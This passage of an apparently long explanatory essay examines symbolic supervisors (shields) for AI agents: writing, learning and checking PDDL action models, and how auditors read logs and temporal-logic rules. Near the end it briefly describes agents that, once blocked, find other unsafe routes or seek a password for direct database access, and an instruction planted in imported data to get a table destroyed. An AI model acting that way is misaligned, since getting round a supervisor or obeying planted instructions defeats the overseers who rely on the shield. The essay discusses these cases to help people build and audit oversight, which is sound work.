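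This bug is an invented example, but an action model has the same gap if its author considered only one order of events. Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that try every legal sequence of calls, so someone must define which sequences are legal. For the 29 libraries they have covered so far, AI agents extracted those rules from code and documentation, and people then checked the results.

### What validators and tests can find

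Software finds some errors in action models more reliably than people do. VAL, a widely used plan validator, detects syntax errors in a model and checks whether a plan's preconditions and goal hold. But it checks plans against the model itself, so it can't tell that the model is missing an effect. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues asked graduate students who knew PDDL to correct 41 actions written by GPT-4. Of the 59 errors the students found, only three were syntax errors. The others were factual errors, such as allowing a robot to pick up an object while other things were stacked on it.

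More ambitious tools look for inconsistencies. Smirnov, Joublin and colleagues (2024), in *Generating consistent PDDL domains with Large Language Models*, check that each fact has the right types of object, that some action uses each starting fact, and that some action can bring about each goal. Almost two thirds of the errors they detected were wrong types or undeclared parameters. Such tools vary in coverage, and Sleath and Bercher (2023), in *Detecting AI Planning Modelling Mistakes*, found that none they tried could detect every error in a set of 56 flawed models they had assembled.

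A complete search of the database model with the 5 GB mistake would give a useful clue by showing that `backup` can never run. In the version with the missing effect, however, every action can run, every fact has a use, and nothing contradicts anything else. No program that reads only the file could find this mistake, because the faulty model correctly describes a different database, one that copies every write into the backup automatically, and nothing in the file determines which database the agent is connected to. Consistency checks can therefore expose some mistakes, but passing them doesn't prove that a rulebook is correct.

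*Goal-constrained Planning Domain Model Verification of Safety Properties* (2018) describes another automated check, in which a program searches a model for action sequences that break a safety property. According to the paper, many of the sequences it finds are ones that a planner pursuing a goal would never produce, and they can distract engineers from the real dangers. The paper proposes ignoring these sequences. That would be risky for a supervisor, because a neural policy may propose steps that no sensible planner would choose.

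Engineers can check the model against the world by testing it on plans whose outcomes they already know, including some that should work and some that should fail at a particular step. A single test that requires the supervisor to refuse a write after a backup would expose the missing effect. But somebody has to think of that test, and an author who had thought of writing after a backup would probably have included the effect in the model.

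A model can pass every test and still be wrong. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher report results for a symbolic repair program on 12 planning models into which researchers had inserted random errors. The program searches for the smallest set of changes that makes every test pass. The repaired models passed every test, but the program made only 41% of the needed corrections, and 31% of the changes it made were wrong. Several repairs often pass the same tests, and the program chooses arbitrarily among the smallest.

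In the database example, an engineer could pass the new test by restoring the missing effect, or by adding a precondition that forbids writing while a fresh backup exists. Both repairs give the same verdicts on the present disc. But on a larger disc with a later deletion, the agent could safely back up, write and back up again, and the model with the extra precondition would reject the write. Whether machines can choose the right repair more often is part of the wider question of whether they can write action models.

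### Defences and their limits

An author who is unsure of an action's effects can include all the plausible ones. This protects the shield's guarantee, but including too many leaves the agent with no permitted actions. Suppose the author assumes that any action except `backup` might make a backup stale. After the deletion, even waiting could then break the rule, so the procedure discards every state, including the start. If the author adds that nothing can affect a backup once the table is gone, the agent has a safe but odd course, in which the shield blocks a backup on the first turn and requires one on the second, immediately before the deletion. The author still has to know which effects to rule out, and can't include an effect on something the model has no symbol for, such as which disc the backup is on.

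Refusing every action that the model doesn't list is a good defence against unknown commands. A supervisor with a list of domain-name operations would have refused `volumeDelete`, provided the agent's call passed through it. Refusing unlisted actions doesn't protect against hidden effects of listed actions, or against outside events, which no supervisor can refuse.

The supervisor can also compare the effects it predicted with those it observes, as PLANEX1 did. In the faulty database, it could compare the time of the backup with the time of the last write to detect that the backup was stale. But by then the agent has used both of its turns, and the deletion comes next. The comparison works better in a rehearsal, or for actions that somebody can undo. When it reveals a wrong effect, engineers need to know which earlier decisions relied on it. *Using Proof Dependencies to Manage Verification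 Projects* (2026) describes this kind of tracing for software proofs, and also recommends reviewing and testing any assumption about code that nobody plans to verify.

Two people can look for mistakes by writing the model separately and comparing the results. *D-VAL* (Shrinah, Long and Eder, 2021) presents a tool that determines whether two action models can solve exactly the same problems, and it took less than 43 seconds for every model tested. If the models disagree, at least one writer has made a mistake, but they could agree and still be wrong because both writers relied on the same faulty documentation. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports that writing formal specifications exposed documentation that misdescribed what functions do, even in a heavily used library.

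Review is more useful when it draws on something that can't share the author's assumptions. Philipp warns that an agent which writes both the code and its tests can build the same mistake into both. Other people's work, the published answers and OpenSSH, exposed the two defects. An action model can be checked against the tool itself. On a copy of the database, an engineer could back up the table, write a row, let the job delete the table and then restore the backup. The row would be missing even if the action model predicted it would be there.

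## Can action models be written or learned by machines?

A language model can write an action model from a description in words, and a learning program can infer one from records of past runs. Both methods now do well on test problems and cost far less than paying an expert. With either method, though, a faulty action model may still look exactly like a correct one, because the easiest automatic checks never compare it with the real tools or surroundings.

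### Parsing, planning and meaning

A PDDL file parses if its syntax is legal, and it is solvable if a planner can find a plan for it. It is faithful if its meaning matches the description. The database model that omits the effect of writing on a backup parses and is solvable, but it is not faithful to any description that states that a write makes the backup stale.

In 2024, language models usually produced files of this sort. The benchmark Planetarium, a collection of 145,918 task descriptions paired with PDDL files, showed that 96.1% of GPT-4o's files parsed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were semantically correct. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* still quoted these figures in April 2026, but they no longer describe current models. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem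 Generation*, ran three newer models on about 60 Planetarium problems each, and allowed two rounds of repair:

| Language model | Passed every automatic check | Equivalent to the reference file |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

So the gap has almost closed on this task, but the task is easy. The descriptions closely follow the structure of the PDDL, and the language model receives a correct action model as input and writes only the problem file.

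Files with numbers and durations are harder to judge because no equivalence test exists for them. Rosa and colleagues therefore counted a file as a match only if it was identical to the reference apart from object names. On 60 such problems, 98.3% of GPT-5.5's files passed the automatic checks but only 6.7% matched the reference. For Opus 4.7, the figures were 93.3% and 25.0%. A file can fail to match and still be a fair translation, so the match rates are lower bounds on the share of fair translations.

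A supervisor needs the action model itself, and early results on generating one were poor. In *TEXT2WORLD*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 16 language models to write action models for 101 domains. They scored the results by F1, which is high only if an action model includes most of the right conditions and few wrong ones. The best language model, DeepSeek-R1, scored below 60% on both preconditions and effects. Most errors were omissions of an essential precondition or effect, which is also the mistake human authors make.

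### How a planner-in-the-loop system repairs its output

Later systems put a planner in the loop, so that the language model can test and revise what it has written. Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, describe one that writes both files from ordinary prose. The prose names the actions but doesn't give their preconditions or effects. The system works like this:

1. The language model drafts the action model and the problem file.
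2. A parser lists syntax errors with their line numbers, and the language model edits those lines.
3. The planner Fast Downward searches for a plan for up to a minute. If there is none, it reports how many actions it discarded because their preconditions can never hold, and whether the goal is reachable.
4. If there is a plan, a second language model compares it with the original prose, without seeing the PDDL, and points out steps that make no sense.
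5. The first language model revises the files and chooses which check to run next. It stops when it judges the work finished, or after 50 rounds.

Jiang and colleagues give an example of a repair in step 3. A generated delivery problem includes the package, the truck and the destination but leaves out the link between two places. The planner finds no route, the feedback identifies the missing link, and the language model adds it.

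However, the planner has no information about the actual roads. Adding the link would have made the file solvable even if the road had been closed. A planner can establish only that at least one plan exists for the file. A missing precondition or an omitted harmful effect usually makes plans easier to find, so the errors that cause false permissions are the least likely to make the planner report a failure. An overly strict precondition is much more likely to do so, because it can make the task impossible.

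Laule and colleagues removed parts of their system in turn, and the results show this happening. Each version attempted the same 106 problems once, with DeepSeek v4 Flash as the language model:

| Feedback available | Invalid file or no plan | Plan that fails in the simulator | Plan that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only file editing | 19 | 19 | 68 |
| Parser and planner | 5 | 28 | 73 |
| Parser, planner and plan critic | 2 | 9 | 95 |

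With the parser and planner, 14 more problems ended with a plan, but only five more ended with a working plan. The critic in step 4 made the larger difference. In one domain, a robot arm sorts rings on pegs, and the generated files often let the arm take a ring from underneath another. The critic raised the success rate in that domain from 40% to 93.3%. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the rate was 75% with the critic and 85% without it, but there were so few problems that the difference may be due to chance.

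The critic is a language model, so its approval does not prove that a file is faithful. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 verdicts from a similar critic by hand and agreed with 13. Three of the 12 files it accepted were unfaithful, and eight of the 12 it rejected were faithful. Their main experiments used GPT-4.1-mini as the critic, and a stronger model may well do better.

Using any of these scores to choose a supervisor's action model raises another problem. PDDLCoder succeeds if one plan runs in the simulator, but that plan tests only the actions and states along its path. A neural policy may propose any action in any state. An action model that lets an agent delete anything at any time can still produce perfect plans for every task that involves no deletion.

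Small language models gain less from repair than from training. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples that a planner had verified. Among the files that parsed, the share the planner could solve rose from 9.7% to 80.1%. Up to five rounds of repair then raised it only to 80.7%.

Human review still catches many problems that automatic checks miss. For DESPITE, the benchmark of dangerous robot tasks, a language model wrote 33,728 tasks with danger conditions. Planning software and a second language model passed 18,219 of them. People then rejected 32.6% of those, including 55.1% of the tasks drawn from a database of social norms. The reviewers also rejected tasks with implausible settings, so not every rejection means a formula was wrong.

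### Repairing a flawed action model

Machines can also correct an action model that a person has written. The symbolic repair program described earlier passes every test but chooses arbitrarily among the smallest repairs. In August 2026 Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher gave the same 12 corrupted models to language models. One version of the prompt contained only the faulty file. The other added the tests. The best language model in each condition, at high reasoning effort, compares with the symbolic program as follows:

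| | Symbolic program | GLM 5.2, without tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro, with tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed corrections made | 41% | 83% | 83% |
| Changes that were right | 69% | 93% | 85% |
| F1 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Tests passed | 100% | 82% | 92% |

The language models find better repairs because they can use the names. The names `write-to-table` and `backup-fresh` suggest that writing to the table should make `backup-fresh` false. To the symbolic program, the names are arbitrary labels, so a repair that forbids writes would be just as good.

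But the language models can't be relied on to pass the tests. The best two each satisfied only 6% of the tests in the Thoughtful domain. Supplying the tests didn't improve the best F1, and for GLM 5.2 it lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.82. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher suspect that reasoning about many long plans at once is too hard, and some prompts overflowed the language model's context window. They also warn that the 12 domains are public, so the language models may have recalled some of the answers.

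They propose letting a language model rank the possible repairs while a symbolic program discards any that fail a test. They haven't built this yet, but it seems the obvious way to combine the two. The method would still depend on informative names, and the experiment left out a domain whose names are deliberately misleading. Real command names can mislead too. For example, a reader couldn't tell from the name `volumeDelete` that the command also deletes the backups.

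### Learning only what past runs support

An action model can also come from records of what happened. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, start from a cautious assumption, that an action needs every fact that was true each time somebody performed it. Each recorded step consists of a state *s*, an action *a* and the next state *s*′, and a state lists negative facts, such as "no fresh backup", as well as positive ones. The learned model is then:

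```
pre(a) = the facts that belong to s in every recorded step with a
eff(a) = the facts that belong to s′ but not to s in at least one such step
```

Suppose every write in the database logs happened when there was no fresh backup. In the learned model, writing then has two preconditions, that the table exists and that there is no fresh backup, and it has no effects. A supervisor using this model would refuse a write after a backup. Here the gap in the data causes a refusal, whereas the effect that the human author forgot caused a false permission. If the logs later include one write after a backup, and record that the backup went stale, the learner drops the backup precondition and adds the missing effect.

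The proof that this always works is short. The true preconditions held every time the action succeeded, so they are all among the learned ones, and any action the learned model allows is possible. A missing effect doesn't make the predicted next state wrong either. The model lacks an effect only if that effect never showed up as a change, which means it was already true before every recorded use of the action. It is therefore among the learned preconditions, so it is true before the action and stays true afterwards, as the model predicts.

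This guarantee holds for any number of runs. With no runs at all, the model allows nothing. More data only make the model more useful, and Stern and Juba calculate how much is enough. Let |*A*| be the number of actions, |*X*| the number of state variables and *d* the largest number of values a variable can take. With probability at least 1 − δ, a planner using the learned model will fail on at most a share ε of new tasks if the number of recorded runs *m* satisfies

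*m* ≥ (2 ln *d* · |*A*| / ε) · (|*X*| + log₂(2|*A*| / δ))

For ten actions, 20 yes-or-no facts and ε = δ = 0.05, this comes to just under 8,000 runs.

In practice, far fewer runs may be enough. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, extended the method to actions with parameters, so that moving any one block teaches the program about moving blocks in general. The number of runs needed no longer depends on the number of objects, and in 12 domains from planning competitions the program recovered the true action model from at most two runs. They also prove that, for both the original method and their own, no other model that the same data can prove safe would allow more actions. The remaining false refusals are therefore unavoidable if the guarantee is kept, and they can be frequent. According to *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024), models of this kind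 "will often discard valid plans".

The assumptions are strict. Effects must be certain, the records must show every fact correctly, and preconditions must be plain lists of facts. The bound also requires recorded and future runs to come from the same mix of tasks. The database doesn't meet the precondition requirement, because "at least 3 GB free" is a comparison. If the logs contain one backup made with 3 GB free and another with 4 GB, no single value of free space appears in both, so the learner drops the condition. The model then allows a backup with 1 GB free. An engineer could prevent this by defining a yes-or-no fact for "enough room", but would have to know that free space matters.

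"Safe" here also means only that actions run and have the predicted effects. If somebody once imported data first and lost the table, the program just learns from the log that importing is possible. A rule against importing first has to come from a safety specification.

Newer learners make weaker assumptions about the data. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (2026) learns readable action models from images alone, with no record of which actions took place. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) handles images in which part of the scene is hidden, and assigns each fact its most probable role in an action. That role may be wrong, so high accuracy is a weaker basis for a supervisor than Stern and Juba's guarantee. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) handles noisy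 observations and more complex effects, but its program chooses its own experiments, and running them on the original database rather than a copy would be reckless.

### Mining rules from good behaviour

Demonstrations can also supply the safety specification. *EvoPlan* derives rules for moving robots from recordings in which everybody behaved acceptably. Such data contain no violations, so the system makes some by distorting the recordings, for instance by raising the speed or moving the robot closer to the vehicle in front. The user specifies only which direction is worse, such as faster or closer, and the system infers the limits from the data. An evolutionary search then looks for a short temporal-logic formula that the real recordings satisfy with a wide margin and the distorted ones don't.

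The search produced a formula with 17 "always" clauses from recordings of people steering robots along pavements. One clause requires a clearance of at least 0.48 metres, and another raises this to 0.6 metres when fewer than three people are nearby. Using the formula as a shield on two navigation policies trained without it cut the share of simulated runs that ended in a collision from 38.1% to 18.5% for one policy and from 30.1% to 5.2% for the other. The share of successful runs changed by about one percentage point. Rules mined from driving logs reduced a driving policy's collisions from 14 to 4.

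These are useful gains from rules that nobody wrote by hand. However, the pavement formula is only a rough description of what is dangerous. In simulated runs without the shield, it flagged only 52% of the contacts with people, and it flagged 22% of the stretches without contact. It also rejected 22% of the demonstrations it was learned from.

The choice of distortions matters more than their strength. Changing their strength across a sixteenfold range moved the limits by a median of 0.6%. But without any crowd-density distortions, the formula kept only 4% of the detection they had contributed, and without those for speed and turning, it kept 10%. A person therefore still has to think of each kind of danger, as when writing a rule by hand. The limits also reflect what the operators did, so if the operators habitually passed too close to people, the rule will permit that too.

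### What cheaper proofs change

Until recently, proving things about software took so much work that few people tried. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found.

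For a supervisor, the most valuable use of easily produced proofs may be to check the action model against the tools' code. At present, whoever writes the model usually takes a command's effects from its documentation. If the tool's source code is available, an AI system could try to prove that the command changes what the action model lists and nothing else. The proof would fail if the model omitted an effect, an error that parsers, planners and most tests can't detect. Proofs could also establish that the supervisor's code carries out the removal procedure correctly.

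This is a much more demanding property than the ones proved so far. For example, Anthropic proved that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error if they are single-threaded and the input stays below a set size. An engineer who relies on that result has to notice those conditions. The method also needs source code, which a hosting company's customers usually don't have, so it can't be applied to physical things such as a kitchen or a pedestrian either.

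A proof checker rejects an invalid proof no matter who wrote it, so people no longer need to read the proofs. They still need to read the statements being proved, because an AI system that misunderstands the task can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement, as happened with the encryption code that Philipp describes. As proofs become easier to produce, there are also many more statements to read. In the database example, a machine might prove every listed effect of every command, but somebody would still have to find out that a scheduled job deletes the table and decide that losing its contents matters.

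## What can an auditor learn from the supervisor?

Whether people or machines wrote the action model, somebody who had no part in it may later have to judge the supervisor. This auditor could be a regulator, a safety officer or an engineer investigating lost data, and may want to know:

- which rules were in force
- why the supervisor allowed or blocked a particular action
- whether any sequence of permitted actions could break a rule
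- why the network proposed the action

A symbolic supervisor can supply evidence on everything here except the network's reasons.

### One log entry

Suppose the database agent's first proposal is to import the new data, and the shield blocks it. A good log entry might look like this:

```
time          2026-11-03 02:14:07
proposed      import
facts         table-exists, free-gb = 4, actions-done = 0
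files         database-model v7, backup-rule v2
precondition  free-gb >= 2: holds
verdict       BLOCK: import leaves the winning region
allowed now   backup, write-to-table, wait
```

The version numbers identify the rules that were in force, if somebody has kept the old files. Rules can change while a system is in service. In the screw-fastening design by Wickramarachchi and colleagues, the torque limit can drop from 0.60 to 0.55 newton metres after repeated faults, once an expert approves the change. Anyone investigating a damaged part needs to know which limit applied at the time.

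The auditor can reproduce the verdict by loading the same files and entering the same facts. If the result differs, either the log or the software is faulty.

To find out whether any permitted sequence could break the rule, the auditor needs the winning region, *W*, but doesn't have to trust the program that computed it. The auditor only has to confirm that *W* contains the starting state, that every state in *W* obeys the rule, and that every permitted action and outside event in those states leads to a state in *W*. The database shield has seven states and eleven such transitions, so a person could check them by hand in a few minutes, and a short program could check a large shield. A monitor's log doesn't include a winning region, because a monitor doesn't compute where its permissions lead, so the auditor would have to search the action model separately.

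All these answers depend on the model. If it omits a second program that can delete the table, the check of the eleven transitions still succeeds.

The log entry doesn't record why the network proposed the import. The agent may not have known about the scheduled job, or it may have put speed first because the user sounded impatient. Someone may have planted an instruction in the new data to get the old table destroyed. The entry would be identical in each case because the shield receives only the proposed action and the facts. An engineer can ask a language model for its reasons, but the answer is another output of the same network and may not describe what happened inside it.

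### Explaining a verdict

The simplest explanation for a blocked action is a failed precondition. If the agent tries to make a backup with 1 GB free, the log can show that a backup needs 3 GB, and the auditor then knows to check the reading of free space. A failed precondition can't explain the blocked import, because the import's precondition holds.

A counterexample run, such as `import`, `wait`, `delete-table`, shows how an action could end in a violation. One such run is enough to show that a fixed plan is unsafe. It isn't enough to justify a shield's decision to block `import`, because the agent might have avoided the violation by doing something other than waiting. After the import, the agent can import again, write or wait, so a full justification needs three runs, all ending in the loss of the table. With more actions and a longer horizon, the justification becomes a branching tree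 that may be far too large to read.

People often want to know why the agent couldn't do something else. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns such a question into an extra constraint on the planning problem. The planner solves the restricted problem, and the user compares the result with the original plan. For example, if an auditor asks why the agent had to wait for the deletion before importing, the restricted problem requires an import among the first two actions. No safe plan meets this requirement, because importing first leaves too little room for the backup, backing up first leaves too little room for the import, and any other order leaves no backup. The auditor could also change the model and find that with one more gigabyte free, the shield would allow the agent to import and then back up, which is more informative for the database's owner than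 a list of states.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, start from the person who is asking. People's understanding of a task often differs from the planner's model, and Chakraborti et al. call an explanation given only in the planner's terms a soliloquy. They look instead for changes to the person's model that would make the planner's choice the best one there too. In their version the two models must agree that a plan is optimal, but *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) describes the method more generally, as reaching agreement on whatever property of the decision is in question. For a supervisor, that property is whether it should allow the action:

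```
find the smallest set E of corrections such that
the person's model, corrected by E, gives the supervisor's verdict
```

Suppose an administrator is surprised that the shield blocked the import. The administrator doesn't know about the scheduled job that deletes the table, thinks an import takes 1 GB when it takes 2 GB, and believes that a backup stays fresh after a write to the table. The smallest explanation corrects the first two errors. If it only mentioned the job, the administrator would still expect 3 GB to be free after the import, just enough for a backup before the deletion. Correcting only the size would leave the administrator unaware that anything deletes the table. The explanation leaves out the third error because it has no bearing on this refusal.

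The method requires knowing what the person believes, which is hard to find out. There may also be several smallest explanations, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* cites evidence that people value some more than others even when they are equivalent in theory.

Model reconciliation poses another danger for auditors because it always corrects the person and never the supervisor. In the faulty model, for example, writing leaves a backup fresh. If an auditor asks why the shield allowed a write after the backup, the computed correction is that writing doesn't make backups stale. A trusting reader might accept this, but an auditor who knows the database would recognize the error in the model. The method can therefore expose a false permission that the log doesn't show, but only if someone with the right knowledge asks about the right decision.

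### Can people read the rules?

None of these explanations helps an auditor who misunderstands the rule. Greenman and colleagues began their research on temporal logic after two of them attended a robot planning talk where the speaker made a mistake while introducing the logic. Neither the speaker nor the rest of the partly trained audience noticed.

Many participants in surveys by Greenman and colleagues misread formulas containing "until". In standard temporal logic, "the table exists until a fresh backup exists" requires that a fresh backup eventually exists. About half of the 57 students in one round, and nine of the 11 in another, showed signs of thinking that the second event need not happen. Others read a formula as describing a light that blinks forever, although a light that never comes on also satisfies it. Greenman and colleagues suspect a kind of confirmation bias, in which readers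 think of one run that fits and look no further. A later project, described in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024), has been building a catalogue of such errors and tests for different groups of users. An organisation could give similar tests to its own auditors.

Judging whether a rule is adequate is harder than paraphrasing it, because the reader has to consider every run the rule permits. In the capture-the-flag experiment by Siu and colleagues, people had three possible answers and were right 45% of the time. They tended to prefer the English versions of the rules, but these didn't make them more accurate, and decision trees didn't help significantly either. Siu et al. also reanalysed the data of Greenman et al. and found signs that those readers, too, had more trouble recognising a violation than a match.

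Perhaps people would do better if they had to work through examples. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested this with 55 adults and a similar game, in which a robot must reach a goal within 30 steps without coming too close to its opponents. Each person judged ten specifications. Two of the three groups had to support each answer with runs that obeyed the specification, either three that won or one that lost. For one of these groups, software rejected any run that broke the specification.

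| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Constructing runs | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Constructing runs, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy weren't significant. The overall 65% isn't clearly an improvement on the earlier 45%, because this time there were only two possible answers and guessing would have scored 50%. Constructing runs nearly doubled the time people took and may have focused them on the wrong cases. In the group without feedback, people who wrongly approved a bad specification were more likely than others to have produced runs that obeyed it. They could follow the rule, but they stopped at examples in which the robot won.

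One participant took a more promising approach: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." Shield synthesis also assumes the worst case, but it treats the environment, not the robot, as the opponent. Hurley and colleagues suggest recruiting people practiced at finding loopholes, such as lawyers and forensic accountants, and using software to search for runs that satisfy a rule but defeat its purpose.

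Professional auditors might do better than these volunteers, but expertise in logic doesn't guarantee it. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) translates dangerous traffic situations into formulas. It reports that a tool for displaying example runs helped even the paper's authors, who have backgrounds in logic.

### Letting software choose the examples

*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents PICK, a tool that finds the revealing examples automatically. It starts from several candidate formulas for the same request, computes cases that some candidates accept and others reject, and asks the user to judge them. It drops a candidate after the user disagrees with it twice. For the two versions of the database rule, `always` and `sometime-before`, a suitable case would be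 a run in which the agent backs up the table and writes to it, and the scheduled job then destroys the table. Anyone who looks after a database can say whether that is acceptable without reading either formula.

In one experiment, crowdworkers had to identify the access policy that matched a description, for example of who may view and grade students' work. There were 50 people in each group:

| Policy | Read the candidates | Judged cases, candidates visible | Judged cases, candidates hidden |
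|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Grading | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Technology | 46% | 60% | 64% |

The gains were significant for accounting, and for grading when the candidates were visible. A separate test using text patterns for dates is even more relevant to auditing, because none of its candidates was correct. Of the people who judged cases, 66–70% rejected every candidate, compared with 26% of those who read the list.

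In a third test, crowdworkers with no assumed knowledge of temporal logic judged sequences of coloured lights and reached the right formula 56% of the time. In earlier studies, people trained in the logic got 43–44% on the same problems. The comparison favours PICK, because its candidates always included the right formula, while the trained people had to write it themselves. The difference was significant on only one of the three problems.

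PICK can reveal a mistake only if the candidates differ on it. If every candidate fails to account for backups stored on the same disc as the table, no example will reveal the omission.

### What users of VeriPlan could check

Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025) built *VeriPlan*, a planning assistant based on GPT-4 that lets ordinary users help set the rules its plans must follow. They tested it on tasks such as cooking for a dinner party or escorting a quarrelling family through a hospital. A language model extracts rules from the user's request, translates them into temporal logic and then back into English, and the user ticks the ones that are right. A model checker, a program that tests a system's possible states against a formula, then compares the generated plan with the rules. If the plan breaks any, the language model tries again, with at most three attempts in total.

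Twelve people tried four versions of the system. They rated the full version significantly above the plain language model for perceived performance, usefulness and satisfaction, and all twelve said that reviewing the rules gave them a sense of control. When Lee and colleagues removed the review step, five participants gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misunderstood their rules and they couldn't correct it. People evidently value the chance to see the rules, and some noticed errors. But the study measured only their impressions, so it doesn't show what share of the wrong rules they caught.

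The users also approved an English paraphrase, which can be right when the formula is wrong. VeriPlan's translator worked from templates, one of which covers the rule that meatballs can't be cooked until somebody has mixed the ingredients:

```
G (¬brownMeatballs U mixingMeatballIngredients)
```

Here G means "always", U means "until" and ¬ means "not". The formula would be correct without the G, which makes the ban apply again at every moment and last until the next mixing. As a result, the meatballs may brown only while somebody is mixing ingredients. A user who saw only the English sentence would have no reason to object.

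VeriPlan's sliders, which let users set how strictly each rule applied, raise another problem for auditors. The checker tested the plan against a sample of the rules, and rules with lower settings were less likely to be included. A plan that breaks a rule can therefore pass because that rule was left out of the sample. One participant chose 70% for the rule that nobody in the hospital may travel unescorted, and four were unsure what the percentages did. To interpret a verdict of "valid", an auditor would need to know the settings and which rules were in the sample.

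### From dozens of rules to thousands

Neither of the two capture-the-flag experiments found that specification length significantly affected accuracy, but the longest specification had only 97 symbols, so they can't show what happens with a large rulebook. If an auditor misreads 15% of short formulas, as the researchers surveyed by Greenman et al. did, they would misread four or five rules in a set of 30 and about 450 in a set of 3,000.

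The number of possible interactions grows even faster, since 30 rules form 435 pairs and 3,000 form about 4.5 million. The supervisor could enforce the earlier rules about free disc space and backups separately, but together they left the agent with nothing it could do. An auditor who read each rule on its own would not have found this conflict.

Several tools help an auditor spot mistranslations in individual rules. *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document*, an AWS announcement from February 2026, describes a service that turns company documents into logical rules and now links those rules to the original text. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), language models explain which part of a requirement each part of a formula expresses. These tools don't show what the rules permit in combination.

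Programs can examine a whole set of rules at once. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) does this with requirements for medical devices, including a dialysis machine, checking for contradictions and ambiguity. According to the paper, these checks give only indirect evidence that the formulas match what the requirements meant, and industrial documents are often ten times larger than the ones it tested.

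With thousands of rules, querying them makes more sense than reading them. An auditor could ask a solver to find any permitted run in which the table disappears while its only backup is on the same disc. The query is the same length for 30 rules or 3,000, although answering it may take much more computation with 3,000. But somebody has to think of the query, and the model needs a symbol for each backup's location.

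### Does a clean log create false confidence?

Advocates of supervisors can concede most of this and still argue that a supervisor makes the auditor's job easier. Anyone can check its seven states and eleven transitions, but examining a large network cannot establish that it will never lose the table. The safety argument then rests on the supervisor and a list of assumptions that people can test separately.

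Critics reply that the supervisor only moves the difficulty into the specification and the grounding. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck and warn of false assurance when a formula is valid in form but wrong in meaning. The low translation rates they cite are out of date for simple tasks, but the objection doesn't depend on them. Hurley and colleagues quote the safety engineer Nancy Leveson as saying that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, not implementation errors". If she is right, a supervisor that perfectly enforces its written requirements still doesn't address the main cause of such accidents.

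A clean log could even make matters worse, because a manager might well find it reassuring and cut back on other precautions. The log of the faulty database shield showed a fresh backup and no violation while the new data were being lost. A thousand more such entries would add no evidence of safety, because the same missing effect would underlie them all.

The best answer to this is that the log also shows an auditor where to look. Each verdict depends on recorded facts and stated effects, which people can compare with outside evidence. For example, an auditor could pick 300 deletions at random from those the shield allowed, and test whether the backups restore all the data that the tables held. If 1% of such deletions had lost data, the chance of finding no failure would be

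0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so a clean sample is good evidence that the true rate is below about 1%. If the sample does reveal a missing effect, one correction to the model changes every later verdict that depends on it. Retraining a network gives no comparable assurance.

The strength of this reply depends on whether anyone can measure what the symbols stand for. It is convincing for backups, free space and torque limits. It is much weaker for a symbol such as "this interruption is welcome", because the auditor has no better way to check it than the supervisor had. It also doesn't cover dangers that have no symbol, because the log doesn't record them. A clean log is therefore reasonable evidence of conformance, but it is evidence of safety only when combined with tests against the world.

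### When the shield blocks more actions

The blocked proposals in the log seem to reveal the most about the network. Suppose the shield blocked 2% of the agent's proposals in March and 6% in April. The policy may have become less safe, but stricter rules, harder tasks or a faulty sensor could equally explain the rise. An agent that repeats one blocked proposal forty times also adds forty blocks to the count.

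Repeatable verdicts help engineers separate these causes. They can run April's proposals through March's rules, and if the rate stays near 6%, the new rules aren't responsible. They can then give March's network the situations recorded in April. If it proposes far fewer forbidden actions than April's network did, the network has probably changed, which is a good reason to investigate before deploying April's network more widely.

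Even then, the rate of blocked proposals is poor evidence of intent. An agent that doesn't know about the scheduled job and one that wants the table destroyed may both keep proposing the import. A falling rate is just as ambiguous, because training that penalises blocked proposals could teach a network either to follow the rules or to reach the same result by a route the rules don't cover. In one study reviewed by Dantas and colleagues, agents that a supervisor had blocked found other unsafe routes.

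An auditor can learn more from what the agent does after a refusal than from the number of refusals. If it makes a backup and waits, it has probably accepted the constraint. If it looks for a password that gives direct access to the database, engineers should be worried whatever its motive, which might just be an order to finish the import by midnight. To learn more about its reasons, engineers have to experiment on the network, for instance by telling the agent about the scheduled job and seeing whether it still proposes the import.

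## Can it supervise language-model agents that follow written procedures?

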